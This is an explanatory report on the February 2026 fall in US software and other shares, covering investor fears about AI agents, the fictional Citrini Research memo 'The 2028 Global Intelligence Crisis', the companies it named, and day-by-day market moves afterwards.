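# The February 2026 "AI scare trade": the fall in US software shares after the Citrini Research note

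## Why were investors already selling software shares before the note appeared?

On Monday 23 February 2026 the three main US share indices each fell by more than 1%, and many sellers of software, IT services, card payments and private loans fell a good deal further. The day before, a little-known firm called Citrini Research had published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 in which AI succeeds and the economy breaks because of it. Several companies that the memo had named were among the losers, as SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) reported. People still discuss the day because a piece of fiction seemed to move the market, and because nobody has settled whether the fear in it was sound. Tedeschi (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*, written for the payments company Stripe, put software shares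 back at roughly their old level by September. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, argued in November that the fear had come early and picked the wrong products first. (The odd word in both titles is traders' slang for the rout in software shares.)

US software shares had been falling since October 2025, months before the note appeared. They fell sharply in January and more sharply in the first week of February, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released tools for office work that people usually do with the software companies' own products. Investors feared that AI would reduce what customers pay for software or make some of it unnecessary.

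### How a software company gets paid

Most large sellers of business software now offer software as a service (SaaS), in which customers pay a subscription to use a program that runs on the seller's computers. Salesforce sells software for managing sales this way, and Workday sells software for managing staff. Writing the program costs a lot, but serving one more subscriber costs little. Customers seldom leave because their records are stored in the system and their staff have learned to use it. Jacobides and Puntoni (2026) describe the result as an investor's dream of high margins, recurring revenue and "sticky customers". Lenders liked the business too. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, ranks software among the most reliable cash-flow businesses of the past decade.

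Software companies usually charge a fee for each employee who uses the product, known as a "seat". PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing* explains that buyers could forecast their bills from their hiring plans, sellers could predict next year's revenue, and investors rewarded companies whose seat counts kept growing. But seat-based pricing also ties the seller's income to the customer's headcount. If a company pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 support staff, its annual bill is $1.2 million. If AI lets 600 people do the same work, the bill drops to $720,000, and the seller loses 40% of its revenue from that customer. Analysts call this seat compression, and Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* reports that the investment bank Piper Sandler cited it on 2 February when it downgraded Adobe and two smaller software firms. Workday, which has historically based its prices on a client's total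 number of employees, concedes on its own blog that per-seat licensing is giving way to a hybrid that also charges for use and results.

A threat like this can cut a share price long before it touches a company's accounts. A share is a claim on all future profits, and for a growing company most of those lie many years out. The textbook formula for a steadily growing stream of cash is

value = C / (r − g),

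where C is next year's cash, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the growth rate they expect to last. With r at 9% and g at 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's cash. Lower g to 3% and it is worth about 17 times, a third less, though next year's cash has not changed by a cent. In February software companies were in about this position. Investors had little quarrel with the current results and a great deal of doubt about g.

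The doubt came from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, launched in January 2026 and works in a user's file folders and web browser. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) describes a worker who has it automatically summarise each new batch of business documents. An agent could hurt a SaaS company by letting its customers employ fewer people. It could also write a substitute for the company's program, and Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) attributes the start of the selling to this second fear.

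Most people follow software shares as a group through the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, known by its ticker IGV. An ETF is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. IGV holds shares in North American software companies and a few interactive media companies, so its price rises and falls with theirs. iShares (2026) lists about 49% of its assets in application software, the programs that office workers use, and 44% in systems software. News reports also quote the S&P 500 software and services index, which covers a different set of companies, so the two show different price changes for the same week.

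### October to the first week of February

The S&P 500's technology sector peaked at the end of October 2025. Ahmed and Krauskopf's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* reports that between 29 October and 5 February, Oracle lost nearly half its value and ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments, lost more than 40%. The S&P 500 as a whole hardly moved, and energy, materials, industrial and consumer-staples shares each gained at least 10%, so investors were moving money from technology into other sectors more than they were leaving the market.

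January was worse, with the S&P North American software index falling 15%, its biggest monthly drop since October 2008, Bloomberg reported. AI agents were only part of the reason. Microsoft fell 10% on 29 January after investors saw slower growth in its cloud sales and reassessed its spending on AI. Results from ServiceNow and the German software company SAP also made investors more cautious.

On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plugins to its Cowork agent. A plugin bundles instructions, commands and links to outside data so that the agent can do one kind of job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* announced the first eleven, all free, including some for sales, finance and marketing, and one that reviews legal documents and flags risks. The heavy selling came on Tuesday 3 February. Salesforce and ServiceNow each lost about 7% that day, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research,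 was down nearly 11% before the US market opened.

Most accounts blame the legal plugin, but a claim by Palantir, a data-analysis company, may also have contributed. On Monday evening, Palantir executives had told investors that the company's AI could cut complex moves between SAP systems from years of work to as little as two weeks. Edwards (2026), in *Tech stocks go into free fall as it dawns on traders*, treats that claim as the main cause of the selling in a session that he says erased $300 billion.

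Companies in the software ETF lost almost $1 trillion in market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) over the seven days to Thursday morning, according to Bloomberg's *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026). Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) used the S&P 500 software index and put the loss at about $830 billion over six straight losing sessions. Those sessions ran from Wednesday 28 January, two days before the plugins existed, to Wednesday 4 February. Both counts therefore include Microsoft's 10% fall on 29 January. Microsoft is worth trillions, so hundreds of billions of dollars of these losses came from worry about cloud growth and spending rather than from the plugins.

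JPMorgan's figure of about $2 trillion for software companies' losses has caused more confusion. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, wrote that the companies had lost that much "last week". In the note he quotes, JPMorgan measured the loss "from the peak" and called the 34% drop the largest over twelve months outside a recession in more than 30 years. Software's share of the S&P 500 shrank from 12.0% to 8.4%. Reuters later reported a loss of $2 trillion since October, half of it in the first two weeks of February, which is consistent with JPMorgan's note.

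The companies' own reports had changed very little. Ford and Reinicke point out that ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed their earnings numbers or told Wall Street that they were losing customers to AI. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson also told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices create "negative momentum, and then other people sell". Short sellers, who borrow shares to sell them and profit if the price drops, had sold about 19% of the ETF's available shares by 5 February, close to a record.

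The nickname dates from that Tuesday, when Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the share-trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg, "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'." He described the mood as "'get me out' style selling". His "we" suggests the desk was already using the word. In April, Jacobides and Puntoni wrote that it had entered the business lexicon.

### Fear that AI would work

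Investors had sold technology shares over AI several times since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, usually because they thought it might disappoint. In the best-known case, in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made them question whether building a good language model required such enormous spending, which threatened the companies that build AI or supply the chips. Investors who sold in February 2026 took AI's abilities more seriously than those who had bought in October. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Software Shock* (2026) contrasts the earlier sell-offs with this one, in which the market was pricing in what capable agents would do to existing software businesses.

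Share prices had a long way to fall because investors had expected so much. *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as saying that as recently as October markets were pricing in a world where "almost every tech company would come out a winner". If agents take over work that customers now do with rented software, some of those companies will lose business.

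Investors also still had an older fear, that spending on AI would never pay off. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet planned to spend more than $600 billion between them in 2026, mostly on AI, and their shares fell as well. This fear is compatible with the fear that AI will displace whole industries. If rival AI companies compete their prices down, customers keep most of the gain, so the old software seller loses its income and the AI builder still earns a poor return. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) quotes Julia Wang of Nomura, who saw the two fears as contradictory. "Those two things can't be true at the same time," she said. Because the fears concern different companies, a day on which all their shares fall doesn't show which fear is causing the fall.

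### Insurance, wealth management, property and freight

In the second week of February, the selling spread beyond software. The table draws on Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) and, for freight, on SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

| Day | Announcement | Falls that day |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 Feb | Insurify, an online insurance platform, puts a tool for comparing car insurance on ChatGPT | S&P 500 insurance index 3.9% |
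| Tue 10 Feb | Altruist, a wealth-management firm, adds AI tax planning | LPL Financial, Raymond James and Charles Schwab more than 7% each |
| Wed 11 Feb | No clear trigger | Property-services firms CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle about 12% each, Cushman & Wakefield nearly 14% |
| Thu 12 Feb | Algorhythm Holdings says customers of its freight platform handle 300% to 400% more volume with no matching rise in staff | Russell 3000 Trucking Index 6.6%, freight broker C.H. Robinson 15% |

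Algorhythm is the case people remember. Until the previous August, it had mainly sold karaoke machines, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Panic Hits Trucking, Transport Stocks* (2026). It had a market value of $6 million, and in its latest reported quarter it had sales of under $2 million and lost almost $3 million. "Never in my wildest dreams would I ever have imagined a day like today," said its chief executive, Gary Atkinson. Ariel Rosa, an analyst at Citigroup, doubted that Algorhythm would upset the freight business but thought it fairly likely that somebody would try. That is probably the most charitable explanation for the selling. Even so, a press release from such a small firm gave investors almost no new information about C.H. Robinson, and by this point the size of a fall was a poor guide to the importance of the announcement before it.

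The same Thursday, the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, its second-worst day since Thanksgiving, though it was still near the record it had set in late January. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, dropped almost 20% after reporting better profits than analysts had expected. But Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, also describes a 12.3% fall in Cisco, the network-equipment maker, which had warned of thinner profit margins. Analysts suspected the rising cost of computer memory was the cause. Gold, silver and cryptocurrencies fell too, which the fear of AI agents replacing software doesn't directly explain.

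The phrase "AI scare trade" caught on during these days. No single person seems to have coined it. Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* traces it to market participants unnerved by selling in industries, such as trucking, that no one had connected with AI before. Axios and Reuters were both using it by Friday 13 February. The phrase covers the shares of any company that investors thought AI might displace, while "SaaSpocalypse" refers only to software.

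The last of these selloffs before the Citrini note came on Friday 20 February. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) announced a limited preview of Claude Code Security for business customers. The tool searches a program's source code for security weaknesses and suggests repairs for a human to approve. CrowdStrike closed down almost 8% and Cloudflare a little over 8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Yet CrowdStrike is best known for software that watches running computers for intruders, and Cloudflare for shielding websites from attack, and neither job is the same as checking source code. OpenAI had also introduced a tool with many of the same abilities about four months earlier.

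## What did the Citrini note say, and which companies did it name?

Two days after the cybersecurity selloff, James van Geelen's small firm, Citrini Research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. It looks back on two years of economic collapse in which most of the fears from the month before publication come true. In the preface, Citrini calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction" in bold type. The closing lines return to February 2026, where Citrini says that some of these events certainly won't happen and advises investors to check which of their holdings depend on assumptions that AI could overturn.

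Van Geelen told Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots on 27 February that he had written the memo in response to the year's market moves. Software, financial-technology and private-equity shares had already fallen while bonds rose, and he wanted a single explanation for these moves, according to the transcript in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). That helps explain why the memo mentions insurance, financial advice and property, sectors that investors had sold two weeks earlier.

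Van Geelen worked as a paramedic while earning a pre-medical degree, according to Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. He became known in late 2022 for announcing a bet against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed. Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* adds that he began selling research on the newsletter platform Substack in 2023, and that Citrini now has about ten staff and more than 119,000 subscribers. Alap Shah had the idea for the note. He runs Lotus Technology Management, a fund that Newswav's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* describes as focused on AI. He and Van Geelen worked out the scenario together, Citrini wrote the text, and Shah published two companion pieces.

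### Software, shopping and card fees

AI agents that write programs did improve sharply in late 2025. In the memo, a competent developer can use one to copy the core of a mid-priced business program in weeks. The copy is rough, but customers can use the possibility of switching to negotiate lower prices. Citrini describes a purchasing manager at a large company whose software supplier expects its usual 5% price rise. He tells the supplier he has been talking to OpenAI about replacing it, and gets a 30% discount. On a $500,000 contract, the supplier keeps the customer but receives $350,000 instead of the $525,000 it expected, a third less. Because companies set their 2026 budgets the previous autumn, these negotiations start to hurt suppliers in the middle of the year.

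Seat compression adds to the damage, because clients that use AI to cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their ServiceNow licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Citrini argues that each company in this position acts sensibly but the combined result is a disaster, because the savings from each round of layoffs pay for the AI that makes the next round possible.

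In the note's scenario, AI agents start to shop for consumers in early 2027. They run in the background on people's phones, comparing prices and renegotiating forgotten subscriptions without being asked. Many companies earn money because their customers are busy, impatient or used to a familiar app. Citrini calls this "friction", and it doesn't slow agents down. Travel sites suffer early because agents can put together a whole trip by themselves. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums that comes from people renewing without shopping around. Commissions for buyers' estate agents fall from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1% in big cities.

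In the note's scenario, coding agents make it cheap to launch a delivery app that competes with DoorDash, and dozens of new apps attract drivers by giving them 90–95% of the delivery fee. Shopping agents then check all the apps for every order and pick the cheapest, so DoorDash no longer benefits from having its app on customers' home screens.

Next, the agents try to cut payment costs. When someone buys with a card, the merchant's side pays interchange, a fee of 2–3% in the memo. The agents switch to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and pay a fraction of a cent instead. Card-issuing banks lose more in the memo than Mastercard and Visa, whose networks carry the payments, because the banks keep most of the interchange.

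India's IT companies export more than $200 billion of services a year, mainly because Indian programmers cost far less than American ones. In the memo, a coding agent costs little more than the electricity it uses, so clients cancel their contracts with the Indian companies, and the rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months.

### From lost salaries to doubtful mortgages

Citrini uses the budget of an imaginary company to show why the layoffs continue. The company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, even though its AI spending has quadrupled. In the memo, companies buy more AI even in a recession, because it saves them money when sales are weak.

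Meanwhile the employees have lost $30 million in pay. The company produces as much as before, so the national accounts look healthy, but computers don't go on holiday or eat in restaurants. The memo's term for this is "ghost GDP", output that never reaches households as income they spend. Citrini calls the whole circle "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". (Engineers would call it positive feedback, since each turn strengthens the next.)

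In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, which is spending on things households can do without. Citrini estimates that losing 2% of these jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. If spending fell only in proportion to the jobs lost, the cut would be 1.5% (2% of 75%). A cut of 3–4% requires the people who lose their jobs to spend much more than the average white-collar worker, or those who keep theirs to cut back too, and both happen in the memo.

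One of the people laid off is a Salesforce product manager, who goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Newcomers like her push down existing drivers' pay. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and weekly claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 that summer. Citrini anticipates the standard objection that new technology has created more jobs than it destroyed for two centuries. It answers that all those new jobs needed people, whereas AI can do most of the next ones as well.

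In the note's scenario, loans to software companies then go bad. Private equity firms have bought many such companies with borrowed money, much of it private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The lenders counted on subscription revenue to continue. When it stops, Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, becomes the largest software default in private credit. Citrini says Zendesk's owners bought it for $10.2 billion in 2022, using $5 billion in private loans. In September 2027 the lenders mark those loans down to 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion.

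Losses like these shouldn't cause a panic, because investors in the funds have committed their money for seven to ten years and can't withdraw it early. But Apollo, KKR and Brookfield have also bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same kind of loan. After the defaults, state regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against such loans. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets when hardly anyone wants to buy, and the markets crash in November 2027.

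In the memo's scenario, the worry has reached home loans by June 2028. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they signed. The borrowers now in trouble made 20% down payments and have excellent credit records, but many have lost the incomes that qualified them. House prices have dropped 11% in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle in a year. Missed payments are still well below their 2008 level, so a full mortgage crisis hasn't happened yet.

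The government is short of money too, because it raises most of its revenue from people's pay. Federal tax receipts are 12% below official projections just as more people need help. Labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers, which a tax on AI computing would partly fund.

### The fall in numbers

On the day of the memo, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is at about 4,960, down 38% from its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000. If the mortgage market cracks, Citrini expects the total fall to rival the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis. A 57% fall from 8,000 would take the index to 3,440, another 31% below 4,960. Citrini rounds the 3,440 to 3,500.

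The S&P 500 had never reached 8,000 when the note came out, so in Citrini's scenario the market as a whole first climbs for another eight months. An investor who believed the note could have held an index fund until the autumn, but would have wanted to sell ServiceNow well before then.

### The companies

Much of the harm in the Citrini note happens to real companies, and the note describes it partly through invented headlines that it credits to Bloomberg, the Financial Times and other news services. Everything in the right-hand column is fiction except the loan to Zendesk, which Blackstone, Apollo and other lenders made in 2022.

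| Company | What happens to it in the memo |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Growth in new contract value slows from 23% to 14%; it cuts 15% of its staff; shares fall 18% (October 2026) |
| Monday.com, Zapier, Asana | Fare much worse than the supplier that had to give a 30% discount |
| DoorDash, Uber | New apps and shopping agents reduce delivery margins to almost nothing |
| Mastercard | Growth in purchases slows from 5.9% to 3.4%; shares fall 9% in a day (spring 2027) |
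| Visa | Shares fall with Mastercard's, then recover some of the loss |
| American Express | Suffers most among the card companies, losing white-collar customers as well as fees |
| Capital One, Synchrony, Discover | Shares fall more than 10% over several weeks |
| Zendesk | Breaks the terms of its loans and defaults (September 2027) |
| Blackstone | Led the group that lent to Zendesk |
| Apollo | Also lent to Zendesk; shares fall 22% in two sessions after Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warns about its life insurer |
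| KKR, Brookfield | Shares fall after Apollo's |
| TCS, Infosys, Wipro | Clients cancel more and more contracts during 2027 |

The harm to the best-known companies is milder than the memo's tone suggests. Mastercard's revenue still grows by 6% in its bad quarter, and ServiceNow still adds more new business than it did a year earlier. Their shares fall because investors expect less growth, as had happened to real software shares that winter. Some companies do well, with Nvidia reporting record revenue and the chipmaker TSMC running its factories at over 95% of capacity.

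The Citrini note did not name IBM, although IBM became one of the most frequently cited losers of the following Monday. Nor did it name the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, mentions all four immediately after writing that many stocks named in the report tanked. A study that measures the note's effect by comparing named companies with others should not count these four as named.

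### How it spread

According to its feed, Citrini Research (2026) published the note at 19:22 GMT on Sunday, just over 19 hours before US share trading opened. The note was free to read, and Citrini also posted it on X. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish," according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Gouws (2026) recalls in *Technology is rain* that white-collar workers worried about their jobs passed it around WhatsApp groups.

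Nobody has a reliable count of how many people had seen the note when trading began. Gouws, writing in March, puts its views on X at that point in the tens of millions. Linas gives 16 million in an article that already includes Monday's share-price falls, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Later figures are higher, with over 22 million in Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity* and 30 million from van Geelen on the Friday. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and far fewer people will have read all 7,000 words. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* reports nearly 8,000 likes and 1,600 reposts on Substack.

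Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, responded to the note on X, writing that shopping agents would transform his industry and that it would have to adapt. Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, published a rebuttal within days. According to Fortune (2026), the firm argued that the note misunderstood both macroeconomics and the speed at which companies adopt technology.

By Friday the prediction market Kalshi was offering a contract on the "Citrini scenario" whose price implied a probability of 11.6%. It pays out if at least three of five conditions are met, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. None of the five involves AI, so an ordinary financial crash could trigger a payout. Trading volume was only about $125,000, so the price is weak evidence of what investors believed.

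### What the authors said afterwards, and what they owned

Both men said the reaction surprised them. "I thought there was going to be a small reaction," Shah told Bloomberg, as quoted by DL News. Van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the note free if he had known shares would respond. He thought investors were already anxious about AI's effect on existing companies, and that the essay made that anxiety acute.

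On Odd Lots, he put the chance of the scenario at "maybe 10, 15 percent" and said his own central forecast was closer to his critics' than to the note's. He thought the story's timeline of three or so years was probably too fast, and that five to fifteen was more likely. He said that if he had expected 30 million views, he would have written about sectors and left out individual companies.

He also conceded points on several steps in the scenario. He agreed that a delivery company's drivers and customers protect it from rivals more than its code does, though he still thought AI agents searching for the lowest price could weaken that protection. He expected shares of companies that keep a business's central records to rebound, since AI makes their own programming cheaper. He thought any trouble in private credit would probably stay contained. He still defended the note as a scenario worth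 considering. In April Citrini wrote that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, "only semi-credible ones".

A firm whose research can move share prices could profit by betting against the shares before it publishes. Fahrutdinov, summarising a Bloomberg profile, reports that Citrini had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. Its model portfolio held Nvidia, Alphabet and the chip companies Macronix and MediaTek, and van Geelen conceded that it wasn't built for a financial crisis. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only three of the twenty companies in the table and doesn't cover Shah's fund, Lotus.

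Shah has a more visible interest in people believing the story because he is also chief executive of Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant that automates tasks online. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* says he could be accused of "talking his book", or promoting what he stands to profit from. Most of Littlebird's developers work in India, where programmers lose their jobs to AI agents in the memo's scenario.

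## What did share prices do between 23 and 27 February?

US software shares fell sharply on Monday 23 February, the first trading day after the Citrini note appeared, but had recovered the whole loss by Wednesday evening. The software ETF rose 1.0% over the week, while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. By the end of the week, chipmakers and financial companies were doing worse than software.

The closing levels below come from the Associated Press report *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) and the agency's reports for the following days. The changes in the software ETF come from *Weekly Wrap* (2026), by the market-news service Briefing.com.

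| Close | S&P 500 | Dow | Nasdaq | Software ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 20 Feb | 6,909.51 | 49,625.97 | 22,886.07 | |
| Mon 23 Feb | 6,837.75 (−1.0%) | 48,804.06 (−1.7%) | 22,627.27 (−1.1%) | −4.7% |
| Tue 24 Feb | 6,890.07 (+0.8%) | 49,174.50 (+0.8%) | 22,863.68 (+1.0%) | +1.9% |
| Wed 25 Feb | 6,946.13 (+0.8%) | 49,482.15 (+0.6%) | 23,152.08 (+1.3%) | +3.1% |
| Thu 26 Feb | 6,908.86 (−0.5%) | 49,499.20 (up less than 0.1%) | 22,878.38 (−1.2%) | +2.2% |
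| Fri 27 Feb | 6,878.88 (−0.4%) | 48,977.92 (−1.1%) | 22,668.21 (−0.9%) | −1.3% |
| Whole week | −0.4% | −1.3% | −1.0% | +1.0% |

The three indices often move differently because they cover and weight companies differently. The S&P 500 weights about 500 large companies by market capitalisation, so Nvidia, the largest, affects it most. The Nasdaq composite also weights by market capitalisation but covers only shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology. The Dow adds up the share prices of 30 companies, so a one-dollar fall in any of those shares lowers the index by the same amount, whatever the company's size.

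### Monday's losers

Monday's fall wasn't exceptional for the market as a whole. The S&P 500 had fallen further, by 1.6%, on Thursday 12 February. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, notes that US shares were briefly up slightly on Monday morning. He puts President Trump's weekend increase in import tariffs first among the reasons for the fall and fear of AI second.

Software was another matter. The ETF fell 4.7%, and the companies in it lost about $224 billion in market capitalisation. That is a lot of money for one day, though it is less than a quarter of what they had lost in the seven days to 5 February. The table lists some of the hardest-hit companies. Most of the figures are from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day, and those for DoorDash and Blackstone are from Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*

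| Company | Main business | Fall on Monday | Named in the Citrini note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | IT services, software and large computers | 13.1% | No |
| Datadog | Software that monitors other software | 11.3% | No |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | 9.8% | No |
| AppLovin | Advertising software | 9.1% | No |
| KKR | Private equity and private credit | 8.9% | Yes |
| Capital One | Credit cards and banking | 8.8% | Yes |
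| American Express | Credit cards | 7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | Food delivery | At least 6% | Yes |
| Blackstone | Private equity and private credit | At least 6% | Yes |

IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000 after news that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old business programming language. Citrini did not mention any of the four companies with the largest falls in the table. The companies it did mention still did much worse than the market, and Prof G Media also reports losses of 4% or more for Uber, Visa, Mastercard and Apollo.

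According to Prof G Media, Alap Shah, who co-wrote the note, confirmed that his hedge fund held "a set of shorts" against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. If any of those shorts were in these companies, they gained value when the shares fell on Monday. The shorts give Shah a more direct interest in the fall than his job at Littlebird does.

The S&P 500's financial sector lost 3.3% that day, while its technology sector lost only 1.1% because chipmakers and hardware companies held up better than software companies. IBM fell by $33.78 a share and American Express by $24.94. Both are among the Dow's 30 companies, which helps explain why the Dow fell so much further than the S&P 500.

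Some investors moved their money into other shares instead of taking it out of the market. Consumer-staples shares, in companies that sell food and household goods, rose 1.5%, healthcare shares 1.2% and utilities 0.7%. Investors often buy these shares when they are nervous because people keep paying for groceries, medicine and electricity whatever happens to the economy. Part of the healthcare gain was unrelated to AI or tariffs. The drugmaker Eli Lilly rose 4.9% because a new obesity drug from its competitor Novo Nordisk had done worse than Lilly's in a trial. Novo Nordisk's US-traded shares fell 16.4%, more than IBM's.

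### Anthropic's event and the rebound

On Tuesday Anthropic held an online event about AI agents for large companies. Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists the main presentation at 9:30 to 10:30 a.m. New York time, so it began as the stock market opened. Anthropic meant the event for executives who choose their company's software, such as chief information officers and general counsels.

The announcements resembled the plugins of 30 January that had frightened investors. Bousquette (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* that Anthropic added plugins for several kinds of office work and connections to Gmail, Docusign, LegalZoom and others. Claude could also now work inside Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint. This time, however, Anthropic stressed that its agent worked with other companies' software and denied that the agent would replace it. For example, workers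 still need Docusign when they ask Claude to send a contract through it.

Shares opened lower, with Nvidia weak, but began to rise during Anthropic's presentation, according to the market-news service Newsquawk. Shares in FactSet, one of the partners Anthropic named, rose 5.9%. FactSet sells financial data and software to analyse it. Deutsche Bank analysts wrote that the event had strengthened their belief that "model providers are unlikely to displace software incumbents", according to Barron's *Review and Preview*.

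ThinkAdvisor's *S&P 500 Rebounds as Anthropic Update Tempers AI Angst* (2026) credits Anthropic for the rebound, and the timing partly supports this. But investors had other reasons to buy on Tuesday. The chipmaker AMD gained 8.8% after agreeing to supply Meta with a very large quantity of AI systems, and PayPal gained 6.7% on a report that Stripe might buy it. A survey also found that consumers were more confident than economists had expected. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for Tuesday also mentions bargain hunting.

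The size of the rebound also counts against giving Anthropic most of the credit. By Tuesday's close the S&P 500 had regained almost three-quarters of Monday's loss, while the software ETF had regained only about two-fifths of its loss. If relief about software had been the main force, software should have recovered faster than the rest of the market. The ETF then rose more on both Wednesday and Thursday than it had on the day of the event.

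The announcement also offered software investors less reassurance than Tuesday's prices implied. Scott White, who runs Anthropic's products for large companies, told Bousquette that he thinks of Cowork as "a front door for work". If employees use older programs through Cowork, those programs will still hold the company's records, but fewer employees may need their own licenses. A partnership with Anthropic therefore doesn't guarantee that a software company's customers will keep paying it as much.

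On Wednesday the ETF rose another 3.1%. Its 5.1% gain over two days brought it back to where it had started the week, before the 4.7% fall. Salesforce gained 3.4% and AppLovin 7.3%. Workday opened lower after giving a cautious forecast, but finished 2.3% higher. Capital One closed at $205.73, within about 1% of its price before the note.

Choe (2026), in *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*, says that US stocks had erased their losses for the week. This was true of the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, but the Dow was still 144 points below the previous Friday's close. Wednesday's gain depended on a few very large companies. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally rose only 0.1%, against 0.8% for the ordinary index.

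Two items in Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) suggest how better-informed people viewed Monday's prices. Uber's chief financial officer bought about $1.6 million of his company's shares on Tuesday, the day after they fell. The Swiss bank UBS raised its rating on IBM from sell to neutral, with a target price of $236. That was above Monday's close of $223.38 but 8% below the previous week's close of $257.16, so UBS expected the shares to recover only part of the loss.

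### Nvidia's record quarter

Nvidia, whose chips do much of the world's AI computing, published its results after trading ended on Wednesday. NVIDIA (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% on the year before, and net income of $43.0 billion, up 94%. More than nine-tenths of the revenue came from data centres, the business that depends most on the AI boom. Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, while analysts had expected less than $72.3 billion. The forecast included no sales of AI computing chips for data centres in China.

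Nvidia's shares fell 5.5% on Thursday, their worst day since the previous April. CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026) attributes this partly to Nvidia beating its forecasts so regularly that another good quarter no longer surprises investors. A share price already reflects what investors expect, and they had come to expect more than analysts' published forecasts.

The other part is the older fear that spending on AI will never pay off, in which case customers such as Alphabet and Amazon might buy fewer chips. One quarter's forecast can't show whether the spending will pay off. The forecast had raised the cash Nvidia was expected to make next year, but investors were still arguing about how long the growth would last, much as they had over ServiceNow and Salesforce a few weeks earlier.

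The S&P 500 fell 37 points on Thursday, even though seven shares in the index rose for every three that fell. CommBank reports that Nvidia alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss, which leaves less than 8 points, or about 0.1%, for all the other companies together. The equal-weighted version of the index gained 0.6%.

Software shares were among those that rose, and the ETF gained 2.2%. Salesforce, which had published its own results on Wednesday evening, climbed 4.0%. In the first hours after the announcements, Salesforce had been down 5.3% and Nvidia up 0.8%, but both moves later reversed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose customers include both AI developers and software companies, told the television channel CNBC that investors were mistaken about AI's threat to software companies.

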